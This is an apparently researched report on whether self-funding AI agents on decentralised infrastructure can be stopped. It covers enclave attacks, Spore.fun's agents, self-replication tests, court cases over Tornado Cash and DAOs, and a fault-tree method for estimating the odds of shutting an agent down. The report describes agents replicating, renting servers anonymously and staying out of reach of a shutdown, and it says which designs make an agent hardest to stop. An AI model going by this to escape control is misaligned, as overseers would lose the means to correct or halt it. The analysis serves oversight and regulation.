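An attestation is only as reliable as the company whose key backs it. Allen and colleagues warn that a chip maker working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. This wouldn't necessarily expose an agent already running elsewhere, but a key service that accepted the fake enclave would give it the agent's key.

TDX is Intel's enclave technology for servers. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), Intel signs the software modules that TDX depends on and supplies the certificates and revocation lists for attestation. If Intel revoked a chip's certificate, a careful key service would refuse to send keys to that chip. The agent could keep running there until the next restart, so revocation is a slow way to stop it. Large models usually also need a graphics chip with its own enclave mode. Nvidia has offered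 this since June 2024, so an agent may depend on two chip makers.

The host can always turn off the machine and may be able to do more. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, explains that the design is meant to protect against a cloud company misusing the software that manages customers' machines, but relies on the company not to attack the running hardware physically.

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on this weak point, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both extract secrets from enclaves and require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered the complete key that certifies attestations on Intel's TDX, which would let an attacker pass off a false enclave as genuine. The paper describes the equipment for another recent attack of this type as low-cost.

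The chip makers had knowingly accepted this risk. Allen and colleagues explain that Intel's original enclaves protected memory more strongly, but the server versions gave up some of that protection to handle far more memory with little loss of speed. The result is fast enough for AI, slowing a model of 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one of 70 billion by close to zero. The AMD primer argues that the attacks confirm that these enclaves are not meant to resist physical tampering, though it adds that AMD has begun to narrow the gap. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a proper fix requires a change to the processor's encryption hardware, so machines already in use will remain exposed.

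*TEE Anchor* also notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an intruder has to reach the machine. On a network where anybody can rent out a computer, the host already has physical access, and an agent with a large wallet gives the host a motive. Enclaves therefore protect keys least well on the most decentralised networks. Some researchers are working on attestations that include evidence of where a machine is, which could help an agent use only machines in guarded data centres, but a few companies could then switch the agent off.

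A locked building also does not stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes such an attack, which extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan. An inspector should ask which generation of chip an agent uses and whether its key service rejects vulnerable chips.

These attacks matter to someone who wants the agent's key, such as a thief or an investigator, but not to someone who only wants to stop the agent.

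### How a model's decision reaches a contract

Some DAOs may not want to give a model a wallet. They could keep the money in a contract that pays out when a model approves, but the contract would need an oracle because it cannot call a model by itself.

Suppose a DAO's contract pays a grant of 500 coins to each project that a model accepts. An applicant sends the contract a transaction containing a proposal. The oracle's computers detect the request, put the proposal into a prompt the DAO has fixed, and run the model. They send the answer back in another transaction. The contract checks that this transaction came from the oracle and, if the answer is yes, pays the applicant.

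If one company runs the oracle, it can pay its friends by reporting false answers. A common remedy is to have several operators obtain the answer independently and combine their results, which works as long as dishonest operators make up less than some share of the total, such as one-third. This is easier with a share price than with a language model, because honest operators may get different answers from the model to the same prompt. The DAO can reduce the problem by asking a yes-or-no question and taking the majority answer.

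Another remedy is to run the model in an enclave and attach an attestation to the answer. Allen and colleagues think this is probably the most practical method for large models. A cryptographic proof of the computation would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it takes far more computing power. In one benchmark they cite, proving a single run took about a minute for a network of roughly 18 million parameters, nearly 4,000 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model.

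A proof of either kind ties an answer to a particular model and input, but doesn't show that the input was true. If the model picks its words partly at random, an operator could also run it ten times and submit only the answer they prefer, with a valid proof. To prevent this, the contract has to fix the source of randomness beforehand and accept only one answer for each request.

No proof can make an oracle's operator respond, and if the operator stops responding, the contract makes no more grants, however reliable the chain is. Allen and colleagues see this as a possible safeguard. They describe a contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument and needs a language model to judge from news reports whether someone has done it. An oracle operator who could see the contract's code could refuse to answer. The operator might also refuse legitimate requests by mistake, and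 criminals might set up an oracle that would answer requests like this one.

### What happened to Spore.fun's agents

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to let agents support themselves. Marvin Tong and the team behind the Phala network launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong followed it for four months for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). They collected 17,214 posts by the first agent, examined transactions and interviewed two developers.

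Each agent ran in an enclave on Phala, issued its own token on the Solana blockchain and paid its computing bills from the proceeds. If its token reached a total value of $500,000, the software created a child with a slightly altered configuration. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down. The first agent had 13 descendants: two children, then generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, but the first agent was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

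That balance would have paid for a server at a dollar an hour for 13 years, if it had kept its value. But the money came from people speculating on a token, not from useful work, and Hu and Rong found that waves of attention on social media affected how the agents fared more than anything in their design did. The death figures also don't show how many agents ran out of money, because an agent that could still pay its bills would have had to shut down if its token missed the target.

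The agents also had human help. When automated traders bought up the children's tokens the moment they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, the developers wrote patches to protect later launches. The developers also kept a kill switch that could end any agent. X had power over the agents too, because it limits how often an account can post and may suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent that lost its X account would have lost its means of attracting buyers.

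In *Sovereign Agents*, published the following year, Hu and Rong cite Spore.fun and write that even the deployer of such agents "cannot unilaterally control or terminate them". Their own case study contradicts this, and the evidence better fits their earlier conclusion that the agents' sovereignty was provisional as long as people controlled the services above the enclave.

### Self-sovereign and unstoppable agents

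*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep operating, and plans and acts without continuing human involvement. It must be able to work unsupervised, fund itself, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. Working unsupervised mostly concerns decisional autonomy, while funding itself and moving between computers contribute to operational autonomy.

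They describe a progression towards this. At first, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computers and can shut it down by withdrawing them. Next, the agent earns enough to pay its own costs but still depends on a particular host. It then learns to set up copies elsewhere, and finally to revise its own strategies and code. The surviving Spore.fun agent could pay its own costs, but its developers could still shut it down with a kill switch.

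An agent pays its own way if its expected revenue over a period, E[R], at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

An agent's costs are running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model whose maker says it costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model around the clock would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 for everything else. So an agent might cover its costs, but one good week isn't much evidence that it could do so for a year. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so that figure is no guide to what agents can earn now.

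An agent that runs out of money can sometimes be revived. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an on-chain agent that freezes when it can't pay and revives when anyone refills its wallet, even decades later. This is realistic for a smart contract, which stays on the ledger at no further cost. But if a model runs on a rented server, the host may delete its files when the rent stops. A donation could then revive the agent only if someone had preserved its key, memory and software.

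Qu and colleagues' second condition, for an agent that copies itself, is that it must create working copies faster than others remove them. If an agent has 20 copies and adds three a week while hosting companies remove five, it will be gone in ten weeks. If it adds six a week, it will grow. This comparison assumes that each removal affects one copy, so it fails when all the copies need the same wallet, key service or model company, because disabling that stops them all.

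Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. They say research is still needed to find out which threats are realistic, and they do not identify an existing agent that nobody can stop.

The phrase "sovereign AI" became contentious in February 2026, when, according to CryptoRank, the developer Sigil Wen announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Buterin replied two days later. According to the Japanese exchange Bitbank, he objected that current models from OpenAI and Anthropic are not truly autonomous, and that relying on them strengthens trust in central companies, which goes against Ethereum's ideals.

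Anyone can check whether that objection applies by finding out which model an agent calls, and the agent's developer could answer it by switching to an open-weight model. Buterin's other objection would then become stronger, because an agent that no company can cut off is further from the people who might correct it. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his warning against lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI. He thought that this produces low-quality output today and, as AI becomes more powerful, increases the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity.

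### Whether an agent can copy itself

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica, including its model weights, software and operating environment, on other machines without human supervision. An agent that uses a company's model cannot do this unless it steals the weights. It can copy its own software to a second server, but both copies stop working if the company closes the service. An agent that uses an open-weight model does not need to steal the weights, because they are publicly available.

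The 2025 evidence on whether models can replicate themselves was mixed, and the models tested are now well out of date. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on separate tasks that replication would require. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, treats the institute's study as weak evidence that models could not replicate, and another 2025 study as weak evidence that they could. Neither study showed an agent replicating for long against realistic obstacles, such as the need to find resources and avoid detection.

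*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports the first tests in which models both broke into another computer and set up a full working copy of themselves there. In earlier work, an open-weight model succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), published a month later, still said that agents cannot replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It relied on the UK institute's work from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. The May result shows that models can do the copying, at least in tests, but not whether the copies could pay their bills for months while hosting companies tried to remove them.

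A trading agent may be able to copy itself to a second server without breaking into anything. If it has an open-weight model, a wallet and a host that accepts cryptocurrency without asking for a name, it can rent the server like any other customer. An inspector should check whether the agent's software lets it rent servers and whether it can access its own weights and key. If the agent's only key is kept in one enclave, it can still start copies of its model elsewhere, but those copies won't be able to spend its money.

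## Find the people and organisations the law can reach

Even when an agent can rent its own servers, somebody wrote its software and launched it, and somebody usually profits from it. A court can order such a person to switch off a server or sign a transaction. It can also punish someone for building a system that nobody can now switch off, although the punishment leaves the system running. People who argue about whether an agent is beyond the law often consider only one of these powers.

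### Listing the people around an agent

Suppose the agent that trades with a DAO's 200,000 coins starts defrauding its customers. To find out whom a court could deal with, an inspector can check the following roles.

| Role | Where to look for a name | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the software | Code repositories, company records | Pay damages; stop publishing updates |
| Deployer, who launched the agent | The account that paid to launch it | Use any remaining power to pause, alter or end it |
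| Key holder | Members of a multisig; whoever controls the key service | Sign a transaction, or refrain from signing one |
| Host | The server's network address, invoices | Switch off the machine, preserve its contents, name the customer |
| Website operator | Domain registration | Take down the site or block some users |
| Voter | Votes on the ledger, posts in the DAO's forum | Pay the DAO's debts, if the law treats voters as partners |
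| Beneficiary | Addresses that receive fees, accounts at exchanges | Return the money |

One person often has several roles. The developer of a small agent may also have launched it, pay its server bill and own much of its token. In a large DAO, the roles may belong to hundreds of people in different countries, and the ledger shows only their blockchain addresses. Their names tend to come from companies that had to collect them, such as regulated exchanges, or that billed the person.

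An order is useful only if the court has some power over the person and the person is able to obey. A judge in Texas can do little to a host abroad who has no American assets and never travels. If a developer has destroyed the only upgrade key, an order to upgrade the contract achieves nothing. A person who cannot obey an order usually has a defence against being punished for disobedience. The inspector should therefore record what each person can still do and, separately, what they did in the past, because they may be liable for past actions even if they can do nothing now.

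### What the Tornado Cash sanctions stopped

Tornado Cash shows how far these powers reach when the contracts can't be changed. A user of the service deposits a set amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and keeps a secret code. Later, the user submits a cryptographic proof from a new address that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays out the same amount. The deposits and withdrawals are public, but observers cannot match them. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) records that in 2020 the developers irreversibly gave up the power to change the pool contracts.

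In August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which banned Americans from using it. According to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. The list initially named the website and 37 contracts, at least 20 of them unchangeable.

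Companies did most of the enforcing. The website went offline, GitHub removed the project's code for a time, and Circle froze the USDC in the contracts. Many of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks also left out the service's transactions, which delayed them. But the pool contracts kept running, and anyone with ether and enough technical skill could use them without the website. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites research by Cristodaro and colleagues that found the service's volume fell sharply because intermediaries like these complied.

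### What the Fifth Circuit decided

Six users sued the Treasury. The main statute behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows the President to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The users argued that the pool contracts were not property. A district court in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling on 26 November 2024.

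The appeals court reasoned that property must be ownable, and that an owner can control a thing and exclude others from it. Levy explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that nobody could update or remove the pool contracts or keep anyone from using them. Even the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from using them.

The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Levin and colleagues explain why this argument failed. A legal contract needs at least two parties, but a user of the pools deals only with software. A service requires human effort, and the judges thought the code was a tool for performing a service rather than the service itself. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which also deals with customers automatically. The appeals court replied that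 a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

The ruling concerns what one word in a statute covers. In its 2024 opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit called the government's concern about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law. Levin and colleagues point out that the reasoning does not clearly extend to contracts that somebody can change, and that the court left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* adds that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the reasoning would seem not to apply to them. Prosecutors also kept nearly all their powers, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*.

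Levy concludes that the decision effectively prevents OFAC from banning Bitcoin under the same laws, because nobody owns the network. That seems right for the network, at least in courts bound by the Fifth Circuit. But whoever holds the key to a particular address can keep everyone else from spending the coins there. An AI agent's bitcoin therefore looks like property under the court's test, and so does the server the agent runs on. If a sanctioned foreigner had an interest in them, OFAC could presumably block both. The ruling would protect only a treasury contract that nobody can change, and most of what an agent needs is under someone's control.

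The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, informed the district court in its *Notice* (2025), and argued that the lawsuit no longer had a purpose. The users objected that the Treasury could not escape a judgment this way, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April, the judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them, as Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*. The delisting covered the website and the contracts but left one of the developers, Roman Semenov, under sanctions, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

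### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

The people who made the contracts could still be prosecuted, even though the contracts themselves escaped sanctions. In May 2024, the District Court of Oost-Brabant in the Netherlands sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering (*Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, 2024). The court traced $1.2 billion of laundered ether to 36 thefts and treated that as a minimum. It also confiscated Pertsev's Porsche and about €1.9 million of his cryptocurrency.

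Pertsev argued that the contracts' design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court answered that the developers were responsible for how the service operated because they had built it to work that way. If he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, the court said, "then he should have built it in". On this reasoning, Pertsev was at fault for helping to design the feature that later took the contracts outside the US sanctions statute.

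His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the judgment treats a neutral tool as the criminal. At a panel reported in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, she said that nobody prosecutes a car manufacturer when robbers use its car to get away. She also asked whether a developer who cannot change code should be responsible forever for what other people do with it.

Her question applies most strongly to someone who publishes a program and then stops working on it. But according to the court, Pertsev discussed the thefts in chat groups, knew that stolen ether was entering the pools, and kept improving the service until his arrest. The judgment is therefore a weaker guide to how courts would treat a developer who had no such knowledge or stopped work early. The conviction is not final. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal, which still had no hearing date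 when the panel took place in 2026. The moderator hoped it would be heard in 2027.

In 2023, American prosecutors charged Semenov and Roman Storm, the third developer. On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could still seek another trial on those. The conviction came more than eight months after the Fifth Circuit's ruling and more than four months after the delisting, so neither did much to limit criminal law.

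Running a mixer is legally much riskier when the operator holds the customers' coins. An appeals court in Washington has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer of this kind. Sterlingov had not put his name on the service, so investigators had to work out who ran it. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges accepted the forensic evidence that linked him to it.

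A court can order the builder of an AI agent to use any kill switch the builder has kept. If the builder has given up the switch, a court that follows the Dutch reasoning may treat its absence as evidence of guilt, at least where the builder expects the agent to do harm.

### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

The founders of bZeroX, a company that ran a trading platform on Ethereum, hoped that a DAO would protect them from regulators. In 2021 they handed control of the platform to token holders, in what became Ooki DAO. One founder told members that if regulators asked the founders to comply, they couldn't really do anything, because they had given everything to the community.

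In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, announced a $250,000 settlement with the company and its two founders over illegal leveraged trading, and sued the DAO itself. The DAO had no office or directors to receive the papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its forum. Industry groups objected that nobody can sue a technology. Judge William Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing the group of people who used the technology to govern themselves, which California law treats as an unincorporated association. He also ordered the CFTC to serve the two founders as token holders.

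Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, fined it $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading in the markets the CFTC regulates. He also ordered the DAO, and any company that provided its web hosting or domain name, to take its website offline. A hosting company can obey that order without a vote by the token holders. The judgment is weaker authority than a decision after a full argument, because no opponent contested the case to the end.

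In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC had treated voting token holders as members of the association, who could therefore be personally liable for its debts. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from taking part in governance. DAO members who let a model vote for them would still own the tokens and presumably bear the legal consequences, though neither the settlement nor the judgment dealt with machine voting.

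The lawsuit over Lido, a service that pools people's ether and stakes it with validators, went further towards making investors answerable. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's token, lost money and sued, claiming that the DAO had sold the tokens without registering them as securities. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument that Lido DAO was not a legal entity that could be sued. He ruled that, on the facts Samuels alleged, it was a general partnership, which people in California can form without paperwork by carrying on a business together for profit.

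Each member of a general partnership is normally liable for the partnership's debts. The judge let the claims proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not describe comparable involvement. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so he decided only that the case could continue.

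These rulings are compatible with the Fifth Circuit's, because a pool contract can have no owner while the people who run a website, vote on fees or share the profits are still an association or a partnership. A DAO that deploys an agent and keeps the agent's earnings looks more like Lido than like the Tornado Cash pools.

### Hu and Rong's governance vacuum

Hu and Rong draw a much bleaker conclusion from Tornado Cash. They argue that licences, audits, fines and prison sentences all depend on telling somebody what to do and relying on that person's response. This requires four conditions, and they think decentralised AI can defeat every one:

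- *Identifiability*: there is someone to address. An anonymous developer can launch an agent that has no known owner.
- *Detectability*: the authorities can observe whether anyone breaks the rules. An enclave hides an agent's computation even from the owner of the machine.
- *Jurisdiction*: some authority has power over the person addressed. An agent can move to a more permissive country, as Bitcoin miners did after China's 2021 ban.
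- *Responsiveness*: the person can understand the order, and obeying it changes what the system does. A cooperative developer without a kill switch fails this condition.

They trace the failures to six layers of technology, each of which can be more or less decentralised: the model's weights, its training, the computers, the harness (the prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent), the agent's identity, and its ownership. Strangers who do not trust each other have already trained a 72-billion-parameter model together over the public internet, and anyone can copy and alter an open-source harness in a few hours.

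In their view, the result is a "governance vacuum" made up of an accountability gap, where nobody can be found to answer for the system, and an incapacitation gap, where someone can be found but cannot stop it. They think either gap is enough to defeat ordinary law. They cite Pertsev as the clearest example of an incapacitation gap, because the pools kept processing transactions while he was in prison.

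As that example shows, the court could not have stopped the pools by putting more pressure on Pertsev. But the research Hu and Rong cite also found that the service lost much of its business when other companies obeyed the sanctions, so the law had a large effect on the system without going through its developers. That may satisfy regulators who want to limit harm, but it would not satisfy someone trying to recover stolen coins.

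The cases are less favourable to them on the other conditions. Investigators identified all three Tornado Cash developers and the operator of Bitcoin Fog, and the CFTC served a DAO through a chat box. Detection was possible because a public ledger recorded every deposit, and sealing an agent in an enclave would not hide its payments or posts. Jurisdiction was an obstacle in one case, since Semenov has not stood trial. However, the authorities knew whom to pursue in these cases, so they cannot show how often a careful developer stays hidden.

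Hu and Rong write that none of the six layers has to be fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation across several of them adds up to a system that no single intervention can govern. This is true only if the agent has a substitute ready for everything it depends on. An agent with open weights, an unknown owner and one rented server stops when the host switches off that server, even if its training was decentralised. Hu and Rong reply that an agent on a conventional cloud service can move when the authorities apply pressure, but it can do so only if somebody has already prepared the backups, keys and money it needs. The developers of Spore.fun, their main AI example, could end any of its agents with a kill switch, even though Spore.fun is decentralised in most of the six layers.

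Hu and Rong also argue that the traditional aims of punishment, including retribution and deterrence, all fail. Retribution did not fail in Pertsev's case, since there was a man to blame and a court blamed him. On deterrence, Hu and Rong point out that his imprisonment had no effect on the running contracts, but the people a prison sentence needs to deter are those thinking of building the next such service. At the panel on Pertsev's appeal, a lawyer for the blockchain company Aztec Labs warned that legal uncertainty would drive developers out of the Netherlands and the EU. He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, the threat of prosecution does change what developers do, even if some of them only move their work elsewhere.

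Hu and Rong instead propose building rules into the technology, so that a forbidden action fails rather than leading to a penalty. They discuss two draft Ethereum standards. ERC-8004 creates public registers of agents' identities and reputations, and an unregistered agent cannot build a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds the payment for a job in a contract until an evaluator confirms the work. Neither would stop an agent that ignored the standard and took direct payment in ether. Hu and Rong accept that such rules bind only the agents that use them, and that agents may move to chains with laxer rules.

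They also concede that somebody has to write these rules, and that the writers can be identified as chip makers, the core developers of blockchains and certification bodies. So the law can still reach people further up the supply chain. This claim is narrower than the claim that there is a legal vacuum, and more convincing. It also raises their main worry, that these rule-writers may gain a great deal of power over agents without a mandate from voters.

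### Whether an AI can use a company's legal personality

A company can own property, sign contracts and appear in court although it has no mind. Some lawyers have asked whether an AI could get these powers by controlling a company, even if no law recognises AI as a person.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) traces the idea of an ownerless company run by a program to Shawn Bayern. He argued in 2016 that US law does not expressly require a human to be behind a limited liability company (LLC). In his scheme, a person sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, then resigns as its only member. If the company survives with no members, the program directs a legal person that no human owns. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and hide crimes, and wanted the law to prevent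 them.

Wyoming's DAO law, which took effect in July 2021, lets a DAO register as an LLC. The law originally allowed the DAO to be "algorithmically managed", meaning that smart contracts rather than members ran it. If an AI's outputs had controlled those contracts, the AI would in practice have been managing a legal person.

However, the law allowed an algorithmically managed DAO to form only if its smart contracts could be updated. In 2022, the legislature changed the provision so that management belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts, and every smart contract the DAO uses must be upgradeable. A DAO also needs a registered agent in Wyoming, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. An LLC under this law is therefore poorly suited to an agent that nobody can stop, since somebody must be able to change the code and the DAO can be served with a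 lawsuit.

Since July 2024, Wyoming has also let nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members become decentralised unincorporated nonprofit associations. A DAO that takes this form is a legal entity separate from its members, who are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Members who fear the outcome of the Lido case therefore have a reason to choose this form, which also gives claimants an organisation to sue.

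Other states have moved to rule out personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024; both also cover animals and inanimate objects. Neither law plainly prevents an ordinary company from doing whatever a model recommends, because the company is the legal person in that arrangement. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 comes closer to addressing Bayern's scheme, since it would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's directors or managers.

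Brensing thinks a company could make an AI easier to hold to account. In his design, the AI acts through an operating company with a defined purpose. A holding company under human control owns the operating company, bears ultimate liability and can undo the arrangement. He reports that a pilot using EU companies is in development. He also suggests that rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners have addressed some of LoPucki's concerns. That became less true in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed there from its disclosure rule.

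Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed a similar "Algorithmic Corporation", which humans own and AIs run. Hu and Rong object that this gives a court someone to address but does not let it halt an agent in an enclave. A court that ruled against the company could still seize the money the agent uses to pay its hosts, if it can reach that money. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, say any legal personhood for AI agents would require the agent to have assets in its own name that a court can seize. An agent whose only wealth is bitcoin under a key that no person can extract would not meet that condition.

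## Combine the checks: a worked assessment

The five checks give an inspector a list of people and companies who could interfere with an agent. Some could stop it alone, while others could stop it only by acting together. To tell them apart, the inspector has to work out what the agent needs and how many suppliers it has for each need.

### The supplier rule

An agent stops when it loses every supplier of something it needs. If it needs a server and has five hosts, it keeps running until it loses all five. But if it also needs money and keeps all of it in one stablecoin, the issuer can stop it by freezing those funds, even if all five hosts are still willing to serve it.

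Engineers draw the same logic as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a breakdown to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes two basic junctions. The fault above an OR-gate occurs if any of the causes below it occurs, while the fault above an AND-gate requires all of them. In the handbook's example of an AND-gate, an electrical circuit loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. In an agent's fault tree, an OR-gate joins the agent's needs, and an AND-gate joins the suppliers of each need.

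Suppose need i has n_i suppliers, and each of them has a probability p_i of cutting the agent off within a week. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so is p_i^n_i, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − p_i^n_i. The agent keeps going only if this holds for every need, so the inspector multiplies these chances together (the symbol ∏ means "multiply") and subtracts the result from 1:

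Chance of stopping the agent = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i^n_i)

If the suppliers of one need have different probabilities, the inspector multiplies those probabilities together instead of raising a single probability to a power. The result is a rough measure of the agent's operational autonomy against one opponent over one week.

### One agent in three arrangements

Suppose an agent runs a fraudulent investment scheme through a smart contract that pays earlier customers out of later customers' deposits. A regulator wants to stop the agent within a week. This agent and all the probabilities in this section are invented for illustration. The checks find:

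- *Contract*: customers deposit ether, and nobody can change, pause or empty the contract.
- *Chain*: the agent uses Ethereum, and the regulator has no realistic chance of getting validators to block it this week.
- *Money*: the agent keeps its own funds in one stablecoin and pays its hosts daily. The issuer has a 0.9 chance of freezing the funds.
- *Computers*: an open-weight model runs in enclaves at five hosting companies in different countries. Any one of them is enough to keep the agent going, and each has a 0.6 chance of cutting it off.
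- *People*: investigators know who launched the agent, but she kept no kill switch.

In case A, the chance that all five hosts cut the agent off is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, so the chance that at least one remains is 0.922. The chance that the money stays usable is 0.1. The agent needs both to continue, so its chance of continuing is 0.922 × 0.1, or 0.092. The chance of stopping it is therefore 1 − 0.092, or about 0.91.

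In case B, the agent holds ether, which its hosts accept. No issuer can freeze ether, so only the hosts can stop the agent, and the chance of stopping it falls to about 0.08.

Case C is the same as case B, except that the developer worries that a host might extract the agent's key from a chip with a known flaw. She therefore makes each enclave renew its copy of the key every day by presenting a new attestation, and all five hosts depend on the same chip maker for these attestations. If the chip maker has a 0.5 chance of refusing to support them, the probability that the agent continues is 0.922 × 0.5 = 0.461, and the chance of stopping it rises to about 0.54.

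| Case (all numbers illustrative) | All five hosts go | The other need fails | The agent stops | The agent stops, if each host's chance is between 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one stablecoin | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| B: ether | 0.08 | None | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.33 |
| C: ether, one chip maker | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on a guess about the hosts. The guess hardly matters in case A, because the issuer alone can stop the agent. In case B the result depends entirely on it, so the inspector should report the range rather than a single figure. A sixth host would cut the chance of stopping the agent from 0.078 to 0.047 in case B, but only from 0.908 to 0.905 in case A. A developer who wants a robust agent should find a second supplier for the most exposed need before adding more of what the agent already has.

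The number of hosts can also make an agent look harder to stop than it is. If the model is so large that it needs three of the five hosts to run, the agent stops once any three are gone. The chance of stopping it in case B then rises from 0.08 to 0.68.

An inspector who distrusts these probabilities can still list what NASA calls the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that bring the system down. Case A has two: the issuer alone, and all five hosts together. Case C also has two, the chip maker alone and all five hosts together. Case B has only one, all five hosts together. The list depends on the agent's design, not on guesses about how a company will behave, so it is more reliable than the probabilities.

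The list also helps test claims that an agent is unstoppable. Allen and colleagues ask how anyone could shut down agents on decentralised infrastructure, "where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene". Case B fits that description, since none of its cut sets has only one member. But five companies could still shut the agent down by acting together, and a regulator can write to all of them.

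### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is that suppliers may fail together. When one failure at an AND-gate changes the conditions for the next, NASA tells analysts to use the probability of the next failure given that the earlier one has happened. A host may be more willing to drop the agent after hearing that a competitor has done so. If the five probabilities in case B are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the chance of losing all five hosts is 0.29, nearly four times the original answer.

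Suppliers may also fail together because of one event, such as a sanctions order that names the agent. Engineers describe this with a "beta factor", the share of each component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values when the parts share their environment, design or maintenance.

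Suppose the beta factor in case B is 20%. Each host has a 0.4 chance of still serving the agent after a week. Assuming that the risk is constant over the week, the calculation splits that chance into two parts:

1. The chance that no shared event happens is 0.4^0.2, or 0.83.
2. The chance that a host survives its own separate risks is 0.4^0.8, or 0.48. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 0.96.
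3. The agent continues with a probability of 0.83 × 0.96, or 0.80, so the chance of stopping it is 0.20.

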